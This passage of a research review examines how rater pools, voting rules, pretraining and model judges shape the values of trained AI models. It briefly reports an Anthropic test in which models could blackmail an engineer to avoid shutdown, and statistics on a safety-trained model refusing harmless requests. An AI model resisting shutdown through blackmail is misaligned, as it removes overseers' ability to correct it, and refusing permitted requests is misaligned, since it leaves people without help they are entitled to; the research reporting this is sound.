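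Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to choose juries. The dataset's raters were 74% white, and the share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was on average 2.9 times as high as among those raters. With these juries, 14% of the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Some of the differences may come from the new model rather than the juries, since the two were introduced together. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can considerably alter the values a filter reflects while using the same labels from the same people.

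Most raters in the dataset labelled only about 20 comments, so the jurors' votes are predictions based on little evidence. A developer also can't include Kenyan jurors if too few Kenyans supplied labels.

Results also vary between datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often second best, but did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. The paper's own model, which sends each judgement to specialised subnetworks according to the rater's demographics, did best on that data. On DICES, where demographics predicted the ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned Llama model did best.

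### Reasons that labels leave out

Even a complete record of votes does not show why people voted as they did. Wang and colleagues studied people's reasons by having 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, about 50 each. Raters scored how harmful each image was to them and would be to others. They could also choose from fixed categories, such as violent or sexual content, and they left 5,372 written comments.

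Many comments gave reasons that the categories did not cover. Fear came up 233 times, sometimes about images that raters did not consider harmful. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, and others mistook red paint for blood. Some objected to the request rather than the result, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A vote would therefore count two raters as agreeing that an image is harmful even if one disapproved of the request and the other disliked a badly drawn face.

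Raters' scores also depended on whose harm they had in mind. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and white raters was 0.39 points when they considered themselves and 0.19 when they considered others. The gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer that asked only about harm to others would have recorded much smaller differences between the same raters.

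The averages also hide cases where the usual pattern reversed. For one image whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe. In a mostly non-Black pool, a majority vote would label that image unsafe and would not record the Black raters' view.

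## Whether differences between rater groups reach the trained model

Training can erase a difference between two pools that remains after the instructions, screening and vote counting. To find out whether it does, researchers have to train models on different groups' labels and compare the models' behaviour.

### Crossing pools with tasks

Testing whether each pool shapes a different part of the model's behaviour requires an experiment in which both pools do both jobs. Suppose a Kenyan pool and an American pool mark the same texts as harmful or harmless and rank the same pairs of answers. Researchers then train four copies of one base model, pairing each pool's harm labels with each pool's rankings, and measure refusals and answer length. These invented results show what they might find.

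| Harm labels from | Rankings from | Borderline jokes refused | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Kenya | 40% | 150 words |
| Kenya | United States | 38% | 190 words |
| United States | Kenya | 30% | 150 words |
| United States | United States | 28% | 190 words |

Here, Kenyan harm labels raise refusals by 10 points whichever pool ranks the answers, and do not affect answer length. Kenyan rankings shorten answers by 40 words but raise refusals by only 2 points. Results like these would support the claim. If the rankings changed refusals as much as the harm labels did, each pool would influence both layers.

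A developer that buys harm labels in Kenya and rankings in the United States has only the model in the second row. That model refuses 38% of the jokes, but the developer cannot tell how many it would have refused with American harm labels. Harm labelling tends to make a model more cautious whoever does it, so the developer cannot infer from the model's caution that the Kenyan raters were cautious.

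Swapping the two pools' jobs would add the third row, where refusals fall from 38% to 30%. This 8-point fall would combine a 10-point fall due to the harm labels with a 2-point rise due to the rankings. Because both sets of labels would have changed, researchers still could not separate the two effects without the other rows.

Researchers would also have to train each combination several times, because two runs on the same labels produce slightly different models.

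None of the studies below trained models for all four combinations, and perhaps no published study has. They can still show whether changing the raters changes the model at all, and whether the effect is limited to one kind of behaviour.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

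All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Unlike in PRISM, participants did not choose the topics, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain differences between groups.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

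The researchers then used DPO to train models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated the training with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware or not.

| Raters compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
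|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The 0.049 difference in emotional awareness means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware.

Changing the raters therefore changed the models, but it is less clear that the models learned each group's values. DPO trains a model only on which answer scored higher, so a group that rated every answer more generously would have produced much the same training data. The groups must have ranked the answers differently, or differed in how clearly their scores separated good answers from bad ones.

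When the researchers trained models on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness, the models' scores for it rose by 0.083. A group with noisier ratings could produce a smaller rise without valuing emotional awareness any less, because the noise would weaken the training. This explanation fits the gender result less well, because women agreed with each other about toxicity exactly as much as men did.

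The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness. If its scoring happens to match white liberals' views of emotional awareness, models trained on their ratings will score higher, even if a conservative would find the other models just as caring. Two experts checked 50 of the scored answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time. Asking the original groups to rate the trained models would have been a more direct test.

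### Whether the effects stay separate

If each pool affects only the quality it rates, changing the raters for one quality should leave the other unchanged. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. Nor did models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness differ significantly in toxicity.

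Training models on ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness also substantially improved the other. Training only on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, compared with 0.083 from training on emotional awareness itself. Training only on emotional awareness cut toxicity by about 0.146, compared with 0.243 from training on toxicity.

The toxicity gap of 0.035 between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about 14% of the total reduction in toxicity. As a rough guide, a proportional gap in emotional awareness would be about 0.01, probably too small for this study to detect.

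The political comparison is more informative. Liberals' and conservatives' models differed by 0.049 in emotional awareness, which was more than half the total gain in that quality. A proportional gap in toxicity would be almost 0.09. The study detected a gap less than half that size between women's and men's models, so it should have detected this one. It found no such gap, which suggests that a preference particular to one group can affect only one quality even when the preferences everyone shares affect both.

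This gives the claim some support, but neither toxicity nor emotional awareness is the same as refusal. The researchers started from models whose makers had tried to remove refusals, so the study mostly measured how models answer rather than whether they answer. Every participant rated both qualities, but the researchers never combined one group's toxicity ratings with another group's emotional awareness ratings.

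The study also provides little evidence about labour tiers. It covered two rich countries, did not train separate models on German and American ratings, and did not test the effect of pay. Some groups were small, too. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of each quality.

### Technical choices that outweigh the choice of raters

Several decisions unrelated to the raters' identity had a larger effect on toxicity than their gender did.

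| Change | Further cut in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 |

The last row compares models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. It shows that two developers could give the same ratings to the same model and still get very different results.

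How the researchers handled disagreement between raters affected toxicity more than twice as much as the raters' gender did. Toxicity fell by 0.242 from the untrained models' level when the researchers kept every rating, and by 0.158 when they took a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting discards useful information contained in the disagreement.

Their voting rule may have exaggerated the loss. Each answer had about three raters and five possible ratings, so all three raters could easily choose different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Using a single rater's score for each answer worked about as well as the vote, with a change of −0.146. Averaging the scores worked almost as well as keeping them all, with a change of −0.229. Three raters giving yes-or-no harm labels can never tie, so a majority vote might cause a smaller loss with those labels.

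Requiring all the raters to agree reduced toxicity by only 0.039, probably in part because it left far fewer examples. A developer that discards disputed labels could therefore end up with a more toxic model without changing its raters.

### Classifiers that do not fit their own group

Researchers can also use classifiers to test whether a group's views carry over into a trained model. Goyal and colleagues had shown that classifiers trained on ratings from three different American pools would block different comments. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked whether a classifier trained on one group's ratings predicts that group's ratings better than it predicts other groups'.

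The researchers showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that differed only in the people they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the two. The researchers combined these answers with an older dataset, trained separate classifiers on different groups' answers, and tested each classifier on every group. Guessing would score 50% in this table.

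| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on white raters | Accuracy on non-white raters |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Non-white raters | 58.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained on white raters' labels predicted non-white raters' labels better than the classifier trained on non-white raters' labels did. Similarly, the classifier trained on labels from people under 38 predicted older people's labels with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the classifier trained on older people's labels.

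Classifiers trained on labels from different gender, race and age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a common test set. The labels therefore affected the classifiers, but did not make each one reproduce its own group's views. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the size of each group and the disagreement within it may have contributed. There were about 1,600 white raters and 1,000 others, which might help to explain the result for race. Group size cannot explain the result for age, since people under 38 made up only about a sixth of the raters.

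The labels are another weakness. The older dataset contained few personal opinions, so the classifiers learned from people's guesses about what the average American would say. Two groups with different values might make similar guesses, which would hide a difference between their own views.

For eight of the nine groups tested, a vote among the group classifiers predicted the group's labels better than a single classifier trained on all the labels. Part of this improvement may come from combining several classifiers rather than from giving each group equal weight, because the vote also improved predictions for groups that already supplied many of the labels, such as white raters and people over 38.

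A small, informal experiment at Stanford trained separate copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on PRISM comparisons from American, British, Chilean and Mexican participants, with about 600 comparisons per country. It found no reliable tendency for a copy to share the opinions of its raters' country, but it could easily have missed one because the model was so small and the comparisons so few.

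### Preferences that grow or disappear in training

The example of the two jokes showed how training can amplify a majority's preference. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by assigning preferences to 60 simulated raters and training models on their choices. Every answer ended with a signature, and most raters favoured answers signed with women's names and with names common among Black Americans. The starting model used each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave women's names a probability of 96% and names common among Black Americans 99%. A model 16 times larger gave almost the same results.

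Most of the simulated raters tended to favor Black names, but a third tended to favor white names. When two answers differed only in whether they used a Black or a white name, the one with the Black name received about 67% of the votes, yet the trained model almost never used a white name.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that a model cannot reproduce differences between individual raters, because it is trained without information about who cast each vote. It can only learn a preference that the pool holds on average.

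Real raters' tastes had less predictable effects. The same researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 experts and crowdworkers compared answers. These raters chose the longer answer about 73% of the time when it was at least 50% longer than the other. When only one answer had formatting, such as headings and lists, they chose it about 73% of the time.

DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, an increase of 96 tokens. But it raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The larger model's answers grew by 68 tokens, also without a clear change in formatting. So a developer cannot predict a model's style just by measuring what its raters like, even when their preference is strong and widely shared.

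The votes also cannot show whether a preference that all the raters share is a bias. If they all choose longer answers, the data look the same whether those answers are better or the raters simply like length. Comparing two pools would show that one likes length more than the other, but not which is right.

Reward models don't learn some of the choices raters make. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harm. Before this training, the model gave the higher score to the answer raters had rejected in 43% of the pairs. Afterwards it still did so in 26% of them, even though it had been trained on them.

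Many of these failures may involve doubtful labels. Where the reward model disagreed with the raters' labels both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with those labels only 34% of the time. Some of them may still reflect sincere minority views.

The training did change the reward model's overall scoring. Other things being equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterward. The advantage of eloquent text shrank from 1.40 points to 0.81. The reward model clearly learned the raters' shared preference for harmless answers, but it did not learn many of their individual choices.

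### Values that come from pretraining

Two reward models can reflect different values even when the same people supplied their data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading open reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They recorded each model's scores for hundreds of possible answers.

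Models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". One developer had used the same preference data with both base models. Its Gemma version gave the highest scores to variations of "Love", and its Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

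Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models from which the reward models started. It was present after pretraining, before any rater had judged an answer. The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models they compared, and was generally wider in larger models. They also trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical preference data and settings, and the difference persisted.

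Anyone who compares two companies' chatbots could mistake a difference in pretraining for a difference between raters. The same problem affects studies of a finished reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match several demographic groups' opinions poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. To attribute this to the raters, researchers would need to compare versions of the same reward model trained on different raters' choices.

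### Evidence from released models

One way to account for pretraining is to compare a base model with the chatbot made from it. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the political opinions of models before and after RLHF with those of 60 American demographic groups. But a change between the two versions could come from the rankings, the example replies or the choice of prompts.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) therefore also examined the intermediate stages. It tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including the finished chatbots Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr.

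In one test, a model read a conversation between two people playing a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models' accuracy on all three was low, about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. OpenChat, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, improved on Mistral's accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian English and 20 for Indian English. The gap between dialects grew from about one point in the base models to as much as 17 in the tuned ones.

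Preference training changed these results much less. Most of the gap in the Mistral models therefore appeared during instruction tuning, before the models were trained on any rankings. The content of the example replies may matter more here than the preferences in the rankings. In a separate test of reading comprehension, Tülu 2 improved in all nine languages tested, although its makers had meant to train it in English. About 13% of its instruction data turned out to be in other languages.

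Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. The table shows how many percentage points closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries. A negative number means it was closer to opinion in the other country.

| Country | Base model | Llama 2 Chat |
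|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chatbot was closer to American opinion. The model's agreement with Americans did not change significantly relative to its agreement with Germans and Australians. This pattern might suggest that American or other Western raters passed on their views.

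But the other three chatbots showed similar trends, and their preference rankings came from GPT-4. A model can evidently move towards American opinion without any Americans ranking its answers, although OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human rankings. Meta has not released the version that preceded that stage, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of its rankings from the effect of its example replies.

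The researchers also found that a clear preference in a reward model did not reach the chatbot. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming different countries. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

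The Starling chatbot was trained on this reward model's scores but ranked countries differently, and its answers about them stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in preference training, so the reward could not change the answers. Raters' views on religious jokes could likewise fail to affect the trained model if the training prompts included few requests for such jokes.

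Some people have suggested that ChatGPT's well-known frequent use of the word "delve" came from African raters, but pretraining is a rival explanation here too. Training could amplify raters' shared preference for a word, as it did the simulated raters' preference for names. But the best-documented African work for ChatGPT is Sama's harm labelling, which did not reward one choice of words over another. In the survey of InstructGPT's contractors, the only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at about 5%, which probably means one person.

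OpenAI may have used other African raters to write or rank answers. But to show that these raters led the model to overuse "delve", we would need evidence that they chose answers containing the word more often than other raters did, and that the base model did not already overuse it.

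## Where models have taken over the labelling

Developers increasingly use models to make judgements that they once bought from raters. Chalkidis noted this shift in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what five companies had published about six families of models. When Anthropic first tried this in 2022, it replaced only the human judgements of harm and kept people for the helpfulness rankings, so the two kinds of behaviour had different sources by design.

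### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained only on human rankings of helpfulness.

In the first stage, the researchers gave this helpful model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written another 140,335. After each answer, the researchers told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite it. They repeated this until each prompt had four revisions. If a crowdworker had asked for a cruel joke about Catholics, the model might have started with the joke about the collection plate and ended with the one about long sermons. The researchers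 then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received both answers and one principle, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure.

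The people who had ranked answers for helpfulness also indirectly influenced the training on harm, because the helpful model wrote the criticisms and revisions. The judge was usually a pretrained model that had not learned from any raters, but the researchers used the helpful model in a variant where the judge reasoned step by step before choosing.

The principles for harm also affected tone. Models trained for too long became harsh or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc and that a wider group should rewrite them.

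The researchers also limited the step-by-step judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, which made the trained models' answers extreme. With the limit, no single comparison could teach a score gap larger than 0.41 points, the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference.

Workers hired through Surge AI found the resulting models less harmful than one trained on human harm comparisons. But Anthropic had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive refusal when both were harmless, and it hadn't told the raters who supplied the older harm comparisons to do this. So the result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people given the same instructions.

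### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control at OpenAI, so they broke the company's policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

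*R* = *R*ₕ + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *R*ₕ is the score from a reward model trained on human rankings of helpfulness, each *p* is the probability of one statement, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt, then adjusted the weights to make better answers score at least one point more than worse ones, as far as possible.

Suppose the policy allows the joke about long sermons, but the helpfulness score is 1.0 for the joke and 1.2 for a polite refusal. The grader assigns "refuses" a probability of 5% for the joke and 95% for the refusal. With a weight of −2 on that statement, the joke's total is 0.9 and the refusal's is −0.7, so the rule reverses the order that the human rankings produced.

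The method needed few human labels. Researchers on the team marked which statements were true of 518 answers and used these labels to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader matched their labels 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. Harm raters could still have had some influence, because a classifier built like OpenAI's moderation system helped select and sort the training prompts.

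Mu and colleagues compared the method with ratings from people who had spent months labelling similar prompts under the same policy. Members of the research team then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training data for safety | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness rankings | 93.6% | 98.1% |
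| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings refused too much, but this is weak evidence about the raters' values. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to their own instructions, which had not specified how often raters should include a bad refusal among the answers to a harmless request. Only a third of those prompts had one, so the reward model saw few examples in which refusing was wrong. The researchers added more bad refusals by hand before making the comparison in the table.

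Another problem seems to come more from the raters' own assumptions. When ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

Written rules can correct such habits. When the researchers added rule-based rewards to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, wrongful refusals by a medium-sized model fell by 16 percentage points. But training on the helpfulness raters' rankings alone also made a model less likely to produce disallowed content, perhaps because those raters preferred polite answers.

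### Deliberative alignment and practice in 2026

Constitutional AI gives the principles only to the model that writes, revises or judges the training examples. The model being trained has to infer them from the results. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules themselves to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model safety prompts and the relevant rules, and collects answers in which the model reasons about those rules. A reward model filters these answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, the same reward model, which has access to the rules, scores new answers during reinforcement learning. People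 write the rules but don't have to write or label any answers.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, its main document on model behaviour. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. It covers tone as well as safety. For example, the model should normally insult a user who asks for it for fun, despite a general rule against abuse. The same employees therefore set targets for both refusals and style. OpenAI adds that different behaviours often need different training methods, and that deliberative alignment is not a complete solution.

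Anthropic has also moved away from the 2022 split. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains what behaviour it wants, including how to be helpful, and why. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on drafts. The law professor Yuval Shany objected that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

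*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, most of the data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was still ordinary chat-based RLHF data. The researchers later had Claude write answers to users facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrite them to fit Claude's constitution. They tested the trained models in invented situations, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for those trained on the first drafts.

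People still do both kinds of work. In a document accompanying Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that paid workers helped improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes material from human trainers and researchers.

A smaller number of people can now affect many more labels. A lawyer who writes a grading criterion affects every answer that a model grades with it, whereas ranking two answers settles only one comparison. The experts whose judgements OpenAI used to train Safety Reasoner, its internal moderation model, similarly affect many labels. If developers hand more of the routine labelling to models, the values of employees and specialists may come to matter more than those of low-paid raters.

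### Public input into the rules

Both companies have invited outsiders to help with the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on proposed rules and added their own through Polis, an online platform for finding statements that groups with different opinions agree on. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

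The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a model on each. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless, and the models expressed similar political views, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. Rewriting much of the constitution therefore changed only some of the model's behaviour.

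For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India and Mexico, to judge answers instead of rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions, which reduces the risk that no answer offers what a participant wants.

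A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

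Participants in this process gave advice but had no vote on the result. During the review, OpenAI's staff weighed participants' preferences against concerns that rankings of single answers could not reveal, such as the risk of mass political manipulation. The company did not go back to participants to ask whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

### Whether a judge inherits its raters' leanings

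The public exercise also depended on how a model interpreted the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had previously been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation. Two judge models given the same instruction to avoid demeaning a religion could disagree about the collection-plate joke if one had learned from devout raters and the other from secular ones. An earlier pool of raters could therefore influence a new model without judging any of its answers.

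If a single model judge has a leaning, it could spread that leaning further than individual raters would, because the leaning affects every label. Raters' personal habits partly cancel out in a large pool.

The evidence is indirect. Ryan and colleagues found that three chatbots moved towards American opinion. All three had learned from GPT-4's rankings, so the shift may reflect the views of GPT-4's own raters, but pretraining or the example replies could also explain it.

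A judge can also be unreliable on unfamiliar material, which is a separate problem from inheriting someone's values. Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select good examples of Claude resisting unethical actions. These examples worked worse than those chosen by a language model with written instructions. The researchers suspect that the preference model was a poor guide to proper behaviour in these situations.

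To test whether a judge passes on its raters' leanings, researchers could train two copies of the same judge on different pools' labels, give both the same rules and have them rank the same answers. They would then train a new model on each set of rankings and compare the results. None of these studies did this, so although such inheritance is plausible, they don't show how strong it is.

### Models as substitutes for particular raters

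A developer might try to replace missing raters by telling a model to answer as a member of their group. Saakyan and colleagues' tests of four small models gave little reason to expect this to work. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the idea on 23 open models with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. These five-point ratings covered how offensive online comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were.

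They compared the probabilities a model gave the five ratings with the share of a group's members who chose each one. A score of 1 means the two match exactly, and 0 means the model put all its probability at one end of the scale while everyone in the group chose the other. Suppose half of a group finds the collection-plate joke not offensive at all and the other half finds it very offensive. A model that puts all its probability on the middle rating gets the average right but scores only 0.5, because it misses the disagreement.

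When given no instruction about identity, the models best matched white, college-educated raters. The average gap between their scores for white and Black raters was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones. The gap already existed after pretraining, so paid raters are unlikely to be its main source. Differences in the number of raters per group may exaggerate the gap.

Telling base models to answer as a member of a group generally moved their ratings closer to that group's. Instruction-tuned models, the kind a developer would normally use as judges, moved closer to white raters and men but further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The problem was worst for offensiveness ratings. This table shows how far each group's ratings differed from the overall average, and how far the instruction moved the tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

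| Group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models rated comments as noticeably more offensive when prompted to answer as a woman. Their ratings seem to reflect a stereotype about who takes offence. A developer that replaced women raters with such a model could add a difference to its labels that real women would not have produced.

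Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause this uneven effect, because it did not appear in the matching base models. Their comparison can't show which part of the later training was responsible, or whether any rater pool contributed. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more than smaller ones from being told whom to represent, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The study covered gender, age, race and education, but not country or pay, so it doesn't show whether a model could stand in for a labour pool in Nairobi.

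## What laboratories disclose about their raters

To find out whether a company's chatbot learned refusals from one rater pool and tone from another, outsiders would first need to know who supplied each set of labels. For each set, they would also need to know the task, the number of raters, their country and pay, the vendor, the instructions, how often the raters agreed, how the developer combined their judgements, and which model the labels were used to train.

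The table compares three older projects with Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic published the details of their own 2022 projects, but most of the facts about Sama come from TIME's investigation.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's comparisons (2022) | Sama's labels for OpenAI (2021–22) | Claude 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ranking answers | Choosing the more helpful or more harmful reply | Labelling sexual abuse, hate speech and violence | Choosing answers, safety evaluation, adversarial testing |
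| Raters | About 40 | About 30 regular workers; 324 people for harm | About three dozen | Not given |
| Country | Nationalities of 19 who answered a survey | United States | Kenya | Not given |
| Pay | Not given | $7.50–9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour | $1.32–2 an hour after tax | Not given |
| Vendor | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Sama | Not named |
| Instructions | Published | Excerpts published | Not published | Not published |
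| Agreement | 73% between raters | 63% with researchers | Not given | Not given |
| Combining labels | Usually one rater per comparison | One rater per comparison | Not given | Not given |

The columns for InstructGPT's contractors and Sama's workers describe different systems, so the two groups are not the two pools in the claim, though they resemble them. The Kenyan workers' labels contributed to a filter for ChatGPT, which came after InstructGPT.

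### Fewer details with each new model

Chalkidis traced the decline in disclosure through public documents about six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey was based on ten questions:

1. What objectives did the developer choose for the model?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which objective takes priority when they conflict?
4. How did the developer set up the rating task?
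5. How did it hire, select and train the raters?
6. Where did the prompts come from?
7. Did the developer filter the preferences it collected?
8. How many did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). The fifth of the ten questions covers the number of raters and their vendor, background and guidelines, but no question covers pay, agreement between raters or the aggregation rule. A company could therefore answer all ten fully and still leave out three of the eight facts.

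The companies disclosed much more about the format of the task than about the raters' selection, training and background. For all six families, raters compared two or more answers to the same prompt, and the early papers often included details such as how raters recorded the strength of a preference. For half the families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the model's objectives.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed information about their raters, and all three later gave much less or none. Over the same period, projects grew from between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons to millions in some cases.

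**OpenAI** is the only company in the survey that published the full instructions it gave its raters, which it did for InstructGPT. In 2023, it referred back to that project when describing GPT-4 and said it had collected more comparisons, but it did not say who provided them. Chalkidis found nothing further about raters in OpenAI's documents for later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

**Anthropic** released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work, and Claude is still the only one of the six families with published preference data. The 2022 raters all lived in the United States. For Claude 2, the company said it had added some human feedback in languages other than English, but did not say how much or where it came from. The pool had therefore probably changed by then, but outsiders cannot tell how.

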